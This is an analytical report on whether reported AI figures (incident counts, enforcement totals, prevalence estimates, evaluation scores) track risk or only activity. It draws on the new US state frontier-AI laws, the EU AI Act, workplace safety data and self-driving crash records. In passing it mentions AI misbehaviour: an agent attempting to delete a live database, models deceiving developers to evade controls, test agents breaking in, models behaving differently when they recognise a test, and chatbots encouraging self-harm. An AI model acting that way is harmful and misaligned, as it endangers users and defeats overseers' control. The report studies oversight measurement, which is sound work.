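# Which Reported Numbers About Deployed AI Track Risk, and Which Track Activity

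## What is reported about AI systems, and what it would mean to track risk

Companies that run AI systems publish numbers about them, and governments have begun to require some. These numbers differ in what an outsider can learn from them. Suppose an AI company bans 20,000 accounts for misuse in one quarter and 40,000 in the next. Twice as many people may have signed up, misuse may have become more common, or the company may have tuned its detector and caught offenders it used to miss, in which case the public is probably safer than before. The ban total is the number of accounts multiplied by the share that misuse the system and the share of those that the company catches, so an outsider can't work out how common misuse is from the total alone.

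Now suppose the same company grades a random sample of conversations and estimates that 12 in every million contain a harmful answer. If the number of users doubles and nothing else changes, that figure stays at about 12. It has its own weaknesses, since the company decides what "harmful" means and a rude reply may count the same as working instructions for a poison. But a change in the figure is at least some evidence that the product or the way people use it has changed.

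### Risk, exposure and the events people count

Standards bodies define "risk" in two ways. In ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management in organisations, it means the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, it means the probability of harm to people combined with the severity of that harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the safety definition for the most capable AI systems because the main aim there is to protect life and physical integrity. This report uses the safety definition too, because it is the only one of the two that a count of injuries or harmful answers could plausibly track.

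That still leaves a choice between risk per use and risk for a whole population. If *p* is the chance that one use leads to harm and *s* is the average severity of that harm, the risk per use is *p × s*. The total over *N* uses is *N × p × s*. The two can move in opposite directions. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a year and 20 harmful answers per million produces 200 harmful answers. If a better version brings the rate down to 8 per million while use grows to 50 million conversations, the total is 400. Each conversation has become safer and the public meets twice as much harm. An engineer comparing two versions of the chatbot wants the rate, and a health ministry planning for casualties wants the total. (Multiplying also sets many small harms equal to one enormous one, a trade that many people would refuse where the harm is a catastrophe.)

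*N* is the exposure, or the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as miles driven, conversations held or hours an AI agent works on its own. The unit matters because an agent that works for ten hours on one instruction has had only one conversation but ten hours in which it could cause harm.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, as defined by the reporting rule in question. Each rule has a reporting threshold, the test that decides whether an event must be reported, so the same event can be reportable under one rule but not another. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when an agent tries to delete a live database and an engineer stops it in time. The reporting rate is the share of incidents that someone notices and reports. Estimating it requires an independent record of the same events, such as hospital files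 or insurance claims.

An evaluation is a test of an AI system under set conditions, usually before release. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) makes the common argument that evaluations alone are not enough, because general-purpose systems keep surprising even their developers once people use them. A newer problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which can change how it behaves. Prevalence is the share of real uses in which a given behaviour or harm occurs. It is usually estimated from a sample, as with the 12 in a million above. An activity metric is a number that changes with the amount of use, testing, enforcement or paperwork, whether or not harm becomes more likely.

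### Who holds which numbers

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the data that arises after a model's release into three kinds. Integration and usage information includes the size of the model's user base, how much each industry uses it and how often it is down. The model host, the firm whose servers run the model, usually has this information. Application usage information describes what people do with a particular product, such as screening job applicants or using it as a therapist. The application's developer usually has it. Incident and impact information covers harms, near misses and wider effects on society, and much of it comes from surveys, incident databases or employment statistics.

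One firm can hold nearly all of this data, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, which it builds, hosts and sells. In other cases the data is split between firms. Mistral built Mistral Large and Microsoft hosts it, while Duolingo sells a language tutor that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, nobody can count the uses. Calculating a rate of harm requires both the number of harms and the number of uses, but the firm that hears about a harm may not be the one that can count the conversations. Stein and colleagues want governments to link these kinds of data for roughly this reason, so that someone can connect an incident to the use that led to it.

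Most evaluation scores are from before release, and counts of paperwork describe the organisation more than the system, so neither fits well into the division between risk and activity. The table includes both because overseers still receive them.

| Number | Example | Who holds the data | What an overseer hopes to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | Injuries linked to a system in a year | Developers, operators and regulators; also victims, courts and the press | How much harm occurs and which failures recur |
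| Near misses | Agent actions that a person stopped in time | Whoever runs the system, often only in internal logs | Which harms may come next |
| Evaluation scores | Share of dangerous test requests that a model refuses | Developers and outside testers | How the system will probably behave after release |
| Usage volumes | Conversations per month, by industry | Model hosts and application developers | Exposure: how many people a failure could reach |
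| Prevalence estimates | Harmful answers per million conversations | Firms that can sample real use | How often a behaviour occurs in practice |
| Enforcement counts | Accounts banned, requests declined | The company enforcing its own rules | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work |
| Process counts | Systems inventoried, staff trained | Compliance offices in companies and agencies | Whether the organisation has controls in place |

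Enforcement counts are hard to classify as measures of risk or activity. Stein and colleagues list account closures among incident and impact data, as a measure of misuse and of how well safeguards work. This seems to overstate what closures show, since a closure is an action by the company, and the harm may have happened earlier or not at all. They also warn that a duty to report misuse gives a company a reason to detect less of it.

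### What the law asks for in December 2026

Very little of the reporting in the table is compulsory. The main rules in the United States are three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) counts all three as enacted. The laws cover developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The dates below come from the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and from the texts of the laws.

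| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
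| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| State's first yearly summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

New York's entry reflects the final version of the act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. California's summary will be the first official count under these laws, and it will go to the legislature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

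The yearly summaries will lack usage figures because the required reports don't include them. California's reporting form, in the statute as CounselStack reproduces it, has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list the same four. A reader of the yearly summary will therefore have a count of events, but to calculate a rate will have to find the amount of use elsewhere or guess it.

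The numerator will probably be small, too. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth category, the closest the laws come to covering near misses, applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even a real break-in by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 met this standard.

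Large developers must also send the states summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They can submit these through California's reporting portal, along with incident reports, according to Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The New York and Illinois texts let each developer define its own danger thresholds and do not prescribe a common test, so two companies' results may not be comparable. These requirements could also be short-lived. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

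The European Union's AI Act also covers more ordinary uses. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on how this should work, with reporting then due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Orrick gives no separate new date for Article 73, but a duty on providers of high-risk systems will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.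 Some of these reports will go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, mainly where one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

The obligations for general-purpose models follow a different timetable. The European Commission treats them as already applicable, and Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the Omnibus left the AI Office's enforcement date at 2 August 2026. According to AI CERTs, incidents involving these models are reported through a separate channel under Article 55. Developers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance, and its safety chapter covers serious-incident reports and model evaluations.

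### Three tests, and a separate question

A number that tracks risk should change when risk changes, and in the right direction. A count of trained staff fails this test because it stays the same when the company releases a more dangerous model. Ban totals rise when misuse spreads, but they also rise when detection improves and misuse becomes harder to get away with, so an increase could mean either higher or lower risk.

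One test of whether a number tracks risk is whether it stays the same when use grows but the chance of harm per use does not. Usage volumes fail this test by definition, and ban totals fail because they also grow with use. However, more use raises total risk even when each use is as safe as before, so a raw incident count that grows with use may accurately reflect total harm and still be a poor sign of whether the system has become less safe. Reporting the rate of harm per use separately from the amount of use solves this problem, because the overseer can multiply the two to estimate total harm.

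*Does the number still track risk when it is used to judge the company reporting it?* Gaming means improving a reported number without improving what it is meant to measure. The 12-in-a-million figure does well on the second test but could do badly on this one. Once a regulator or newspaper ranks companies by it, a company can lower its rate without making users safer by narrowing its definition of harm, using a more lenient grader, or leaving its business customers out of the sample. The same pressure can also make companies measure risk less carefully. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company has a reason to do a risk assessment badly or skip it if the duty to report arises only from that assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

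Even a good prevalence estimate is of little use to an agency with no power to demand a fix. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in health care works best when standard corrective actions follow from it. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports developers send and may pass them on to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but no corrective step follows automatically. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, which makes it hard for outsiders to push for one. The published inventories of AI uses in US federal agencies suggest that openness doesn't guarantee corrective action either.

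Statistical reasoning alone can settle part of the first two tests. The rest of the evidence on them comes from comparing reported figures with independent records, pre-release test results with behaviour after release, and both with measurements from live use. The best evidence on the third test is older and mostly unrelated to AI. It comes from governments that attached consequences to performance figures. Studies of what reporting costs, and of how officials use the numbers they receive, are relevant to whether anyone acts on those numbers.

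## Why a count of incidents is not a measure of risk

The number of incident reports an agency should expect in a year is the product of four quantities:

*expected reports = N × p × d × r*

As before, *N* is exposure and *p* is the chance that one use leads to harm. Here, *d* is the chance that someone notices the harm and connects it with an AI system, and *r* is the chance that whoever noticed it files a report. The reporting rate is *d* times *r*. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) break counts down in nearly the same way, into exposure, harm per exposure and the tendency to report. The two papers share three authors, so their agreement is weak corroboration, but the breakdown hardly depends on it because it is arithmetic.

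It helps to separate *d* and *r* because they change for different reasons. A company that starts logging everything its agents do will notice more harms, but whether it reports them depends largely on its lawyers. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that a company that records harms caused by its AI may be preparing evidence for the people suing it. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, and has waited eight years for companies to contribute more. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 more lawsuits pending the outcome. A verdict like that could lower *r* across the industry within weeks without any change in the products.

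The formula leaves out false reports and assumes that each event produces at most one report, although newspapers often cover the same event many times. It also leaves out severity, so a bruise counts as much as a death.

### One count, several histories

Suppose an agency receives 10 reports about a chatbot in one year and 60 in the next. Here is one set of facts that would produce those numbers.

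| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 50 million | × 5 |
| Harms per 100,000 uses | 2 | 1 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 200 | 500 | × 2.5 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 12% | × 2.4 |
| Reports | 10 | 60 | × 6 |

The agency sees only the bottom row and cannot tell from it why the count rose. The row would be the same if use and the reporting rate had stayed at their Year 1 levels while the chatbot became six times as dangerous, with 12 harms per 100,000 uses and 1,200 harms in all. It would also be the same if only the reporting rate had changed, rising from 5% to 30%, with 200 harms in both years.

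Which row of the table matters depends on what an official has to decide. An official comparing two versions of the chatbot needs the harm per use, which has halved, while one planning medical care needs the total harm, which is up by 300. A legislator who wants to know whether a reporting duty is working needs the reporting rate, which more than doubled. The sixfold rise in reports mostly helps the agency decide how many people it needs to read them.

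Mengesha and colleagues propose sorting such cases into four categories, based on an analyst's estimates of whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. When both rise, the problem is "Escalating". The example above is "Mitigating", because exposure is up and harm per use is down. They take this pattern to suggest that safeguards are working, and recommend continued monitoring. The label is fair for the chatbot but odd for a year in which total harm rose 2.5 times. Their scheme also lets the analyst decline to classify a problem, for instance when experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100. This seems right, since missing data can otherwise be mistaken for an absence of harm.

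An analyst who doesn't know the reporting rate can still learn something from the trend if the rate has stayed constant, because a constant rate cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. Had the chatbot's reporting rate stayed at 5%, Year 2 would have brought 25 reports, and the count would have grown 2.5 times, as fast as harm did. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they say that stable biases distort trends less than absolute numbers. But few people would call the reporting of AI harms stable at the moment, because new legal duties are starting, lawsuits are multiplying and press attention comes and goes. Where no law compels reports, the count may follow news coverage more than events, as Abraham and colleagues found when they compared press-based counts of self-driving incidents with California's compulsory crash reports.

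For their own test case, Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many conversations an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, another sixfold rise. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. The 2025 entries included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The researchers estimated that the entries stood for two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 estimate must come from the composite accounts. The estimate of harms rose at least five-thousandfold, and neither that increase nor the sixfold rise in entries is a good guide to how the rate changed.

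### What zero incidents shows

A record of no incidents does carry some information about risk, and it is possible to work out how much. If every use has the same small chance *p* of causing harm, and one use has no effect on the next, the chance of getting through *N* uses without harm is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or very nearly e^(−*pN*). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

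*pN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/N*

If *N* uses produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/*N*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no harm in *N* uses would be less than 5%. A million conversations without harm are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 per million. If the company grows to 50 million conversations a year because of that record, the record is compatible with 150 harms a year.

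*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes on US roads had killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

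Google's cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without killing anyone. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate as high as about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, over 200 times the rate on American roads. The cars were probably far less dangerous than that. But even at the human rate, the expected number of deaths in 1.3 million miles is about 0.014, so a record with no deaths was almost certain whether the cars were better than human drivers, as good, or several times worse.

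The figure of 275 million miles is also a best case, because it applies only if nobody dies. If there are deaths, the analyst has to estimate a rate instead of bounding it, which takes many more miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three kinds of event, based on the rates they used for human drivers.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
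|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than this, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% better than for human drivers* | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*With an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

The middle figure for deaths is easy to check. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that requires 8.8 billion miles. Deaths are rarer with a safer system, so a regulator who wants proof of safety from experience has to wait longer for it.

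The rule of three also assumes that someone notices and reports every harm. If only a fraction *q* of harms reach the agency, the bound becomes 3/(*Nq*). At the 5% reporting rate of Year 1 in the example, a million uses with no reports are consistent with up to 60 harms per million. If the reporting rate is unknown, there is no useful bound. Abraham and colleagues therefore name the first stage of their incident scheme "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn against treating it as evidence that no harm has occurred. If California's first yearly summary lists no critical safety incidents, readers will have neither the *N* nor the *q* needed to calculate a bound.

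The assumption that uses are independent and identical also fits AI systems badly. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a trick for getting around its safeguards that someone posts one day can work in thousands of conversations the next. Each time the developer changes the model, part of the incident-free record belongs to a version that nobody is running any more.

### Reports that arrive late

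Reports also take time to arrive, and the delay varies by type of incident. For the 75 self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database, the average delay between event and report was 170 days. For incidents involving deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, the median delay since 2021 was one day. A chart of both types over the past year would therefore be nearly complete for deepfakes but would omit many recent self-driving incidents.

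The effect of reporting delays on a trend depends on which date the agency uses. Suppose 100 reportable harms occur every month, and that half are reported by the end of the month and a total of 90% within the next six months. At the end of December, an analyst who sorts the reports by date of event will find 90 for June and 50 for December. The chart will show a steady improvement even though the number of harms has not changed, and a chart made the same way a year later will show the same improvement.

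Sorting by date of report removes the false improvement, but the count then shifts whenever the reporting delay changes. Say 100 incidents happen each month and reports have always taken six months, and a new rule cuts this to three days for new incidents. For the next six months the agency receives about 200 reports a month, half of them about old incidents, and then the number falls back to 100. Someone who didn't know about the rule would think that incidents had doubled and then fallen by half.

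Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease reports and usually correct for it by "nowcasting". They use past delays to estimate what share of a month's reports should have arrived by now, then divide the count by that share, so December's 50 becomes 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100. Abraham and colleagues use a version of this method. It works only while delays follow their past pattern, and it is weakest for the most recent events, which are the ones officials ask about. If only 5% of a month's reports have arrived, two reports give an estimate of 40 incidents and three give 60.

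### Whether small harms predict large ones

Deaths and disasters are too rare to count, so people sometimes count something more common and assume that the two rise and fall together. This idea is decades old in industrial safety, where its best-known form is the pyramid that Herbert Heinrich popularised in *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Minor injuries form the base and deaths the tip. The pyramid is usually read to mean that the layers keep fixed proportions and have the same causes. If that is right, a firm that reduces its minor injuries will also prevent deaths.

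The standard American measure of workplace injuries and illnesses is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Broadly, a case is recordable under federal rules if it needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work. TRIR has a common definition and accounts for hours worked, so it avoids some of the faults of a raw count. Firms use it to choose contractors and judge managers.

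*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tested how well an organisation's past total recordable incident rate (TRIR) predicts its later rate. Ten construction organisations provided monthly figures for recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. The researchers fitted several statistical models to each organisation's injury record, kept the best one, and used repeated resampling and simulation to test the predictions. They concluded that the rate was 96–98% random and that at least 100 months of data were needed before past rates became a reasonable guide to future ones.

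The exact percentage deserves some caution because Hallowell and colleagues describe it in two different ways, as the share of variation that is random and as the share of trials in which the best model failed to predict the rate. They also say the data cover 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would take more than 100 million full-time workers 15 years. Ten construction organisations can't have employed that many people, so the authors may have meant billions.

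The broader result still holds despite these problems, because it follows from how few injuries a single firm has. A firm with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, but the new interval runs from 0.55 to 7.29, so there is no statistical reason to think that anything has changed. Fifty people who work a full year without a recordable injury have an interval from 0 to 7.68, which includes the average for American construction, a figure below 4. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a firm would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year. "Random" here means that the changes a manager sees from month to month, and may earn a bonus for, are mostly luck, even though the injuries themselves have causes.

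Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between TRIR and deaths, and they treat this as a refutation of the pyramid. That goes a little far, because the ten organisations had few deaths, and a test on so few could easily miss a weak connection. Still, the finding means that a firm with a falling injury rate has no grounds to assume that its risk of a fatal accident is falling too.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to review safety management at all five of its American refineries. The Baker Panel left the causes of the explosion to other investigators. Its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety,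 which concerns leaks, overpressure, corrosion and other failures that can lead to a fire or explosion. BP had worked hard on personal safety and had greatly improved its injury rates. The panel concluded that BP had mistakenly taken those rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, and that this gave the company false confidence.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), managers at the Texas City refinery told a visiting BP chief executive in July 2004 that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". But between 2002 and 2004, incidents in which material escaped from the equipment holding it had risen from 399 to 607 a year. BP tracked this number but did not use it to manage the refinery. Senior executives considered intervening but held back because injury rates had improved. A business plan for the site, dated eight days before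 the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, relied on much the same number, concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* quotes an investigator who said that the agency had done only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents going back to 1985.

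### When near misses do help

Texas City can also support the opposite lesson, that BP should have paid more attention to small events, but different ones from those it chose. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites industry guidance that near misses and similar warnings come before almost all serious accidents. A leak and an explosion both begin when equipment fails to contain its contents, while a fall on the stairs has little to do with either. The disaster began when workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which had happened before.

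The argument can be put as a product of two factors:

*rate of explosions = rate of leaks × chance that a leak leads to an explosion*

Leaks are common enough to measure well. A count of 607 would vary by about 25 from year to year by chance, so the rise from 399 was far too large to be random. But the count does not measure the second factor, how dangerous each leak is. If managers park workers' trailers next to a hazardous unit, or an alarm stops working, each leak becomes more dangerous while the number of leaks stays the same. A count of near misses therefore tracks the risk of a disaster only if near misses and disasters share a cause and the remaining safeguards work about as well as before.

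The leak count also depends on the share of leaks that get reported. Some of the rise at Texas City could have come from better reporting, although the 2005 business plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a risk. And a single refinery that exploded can't show how often a rise in leaks comes before a disaster, because refineries where leaks rose without an explosion don't get similarly detailed investigations.

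For AI, this makes the kind of near miss counted more important than the number. When an engineer stops an agent from deleting a live database, the agent has made the same error that would have destroyed the data if no one had intervened. Rude replies have no such connection to the loss of a database, however many there are. The American state laws include only one kind of near miss, a model deceiving its developer. This is a good choice because a serious loss of control could plausibly start that way, but the laws' high threshold will exclude most of the smaller cases that would be frequent enough to measure.

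## Self-driving cars: crashes, disengagements and miles driven

Self-driving cars are the main exception to the rule that outsiders have to guess both how many harms an AI system causes and how much it is used. Since 2014, California has required companies that test them on public roads to report every collision, however slight the damage, and to report each year how many miles the cars drove themselves. A federal order has required crash reports nationwide since 2021. The mile is an obvious unit of exposure, and researchers can compare the cars with human drivers using police crash records. Abraham and colleagues know of no other kind of AI for which harms must be reported and use is measured.

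No national rule requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, is the only one that publishes enough data for researchers to calculate a driverless crash rate.

### Press reports against compulsory reports

Because California's reports are compulsory, they can serve as an independent record against which to check a count built from news stories. Abraham and colleagues set the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database beside the collisions that companies reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, and the DMV had up to 22 collisions. (The paper gives the period as 85 months, but those dates span 74, so either the dates or the total must be wrong.)

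The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that level, one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. News often lags events, so the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months. Even that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.23 if the data cover 74 months, or about 0.21 if they cover 85.

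They then sorted each month into one of the phases in their scheme, such as "Rapid Expansion" or "Endemic and Mitigated", once using the database and once using the DMV's collisions. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who assign labels at random will sometimes pick the same one, and here luck alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond luck the two sources achieved:

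*κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An official who used the database to decide which phase California was in would have done barely better than guessing at random.

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV record fell to almost nothing, but the database's incident level was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a burst of press coverage. Although the rise was not statistically significant, the database showed no sign that the cars had stopped operating.

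The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, which covers the whole country and includes events that are not collisions, such as a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, so its count need not rise and fall with the DMV's. Even an exact match would not make the database a good measure of risk, because the DMV records only collisions, most of which are minor, and their number grows with testing. Severity was also hard to judge from the database. The rating that the researchers used turned out to measure national security impact, and it put none of the 75 incidents in its top category, although they included deaths involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018.

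Abraham and colleagues also estimated a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database had 39 incidents and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell slightly, but if the true rate had been flat, chance alone would have produced a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The researchers suggest that increased driving, rather than increased danger, explains the number of incidents. They may well be right, but the slope is too uncertain to establish this.

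Worse, the rate's incidents and miles cover different driving. The incidents came from several states, but the miles came only from California, in reports that cover testing and not commercial service. All the companies together never reported more than 1.05 million miles in a month. But Waymo alone drove about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, an average of more than 1.5 million a month, according to its own figures, which *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reproduces.

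### The federal crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, wanted crash reports under its Standing General Order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. The order requires a company to report a crash if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. At first, almost any physical contact counted as a crash. One report describes a car that scraped its underside as it turned into a parking lot.

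An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum levels of property damage for reporting a crash, close to those at which human drivers must call the police (often $1,000), so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable. Teoh and colleagues read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that 78% of the 736 genuine crashes on public roads were too minor for a reasonable person to report. If the new rule excludes roughly the same crashes, the count for a given amount of driving will have dropped by about three-quarters in June 2025 without the cars becoming any safer.

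The total didn't drop, apparently because driving grew so fast. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, gives a total of 927 crashes reported in the previous 12 months. Teoh and colleagues had found 977 separate incidents in the first three and a half years, when companies had to report more kinds of crashes. The newer figure may include duplicates, which are common. General Motors and Cruise both reported each Cruise crash, and Waymo's contractor for test drivers reported crashes that Waymo had also reported. A plot of these counts would show a steep rise in crashes, but that rise combines a large increase in miles with a large cut in what companies must report, which lowers the count.

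Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, also found that companies in the same files record driverless cars differently. Waymo marks a car with nobody at the wheel as having no driver, while Cruise marked its cars as having a remote one. A researcher who keeps only the crashes marked "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, and may believe the result describes the industry.

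The order also treats a tow as a sign of a serious crash, which is reasonable for a car with a human driver. In Jang's data, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. If damage explained the difference, the other vehicle would be towed more often, because the automated car is usually standing still when it is hit. Jang attributes the difference to companies collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, whether or not it is damaged. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, backing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious backing crashes remained.

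Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the crashes by type from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang thinks the model picked up the companies' framing, despite instructions to use only the points of contact. If so, the written part of a compulsory report can mislead even when the company files on time and includes everything the form requires.

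### Waymo and the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers have done most of the research on whether its cars crash less than people do. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) studied 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than expected from human benchmarks. They reached no conclusion about crashes with any property damage, because there is no human benchmark that includes every minor crash. The latest journal version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also led by Kusano, extends the work to 56.7 million miles and splits crashes into eleven types. Jang summarises its main result as a reduction in crashes concentrated in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

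Waymo's headline figure has risen slightly since then. The company reported a 92% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 170 million miles, and 94% by March 2026, with more than 220 million miles (Quartz, 2026). The latest claim is in the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* (2026). The samples are large, and there is little doubt about the direction of the result. But the research was written by Waymo employees, and Waymo chose to publish its mileage while its competitors did not.

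The best outside check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. They had to use Waymo's mileage, but took the crashes from the federal files and the human figures from police records in California, Arizona and Texas. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million miles. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), so Waymo's rate was between 60% and 75% lower. For crashes with a known non-fatal injury, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32).

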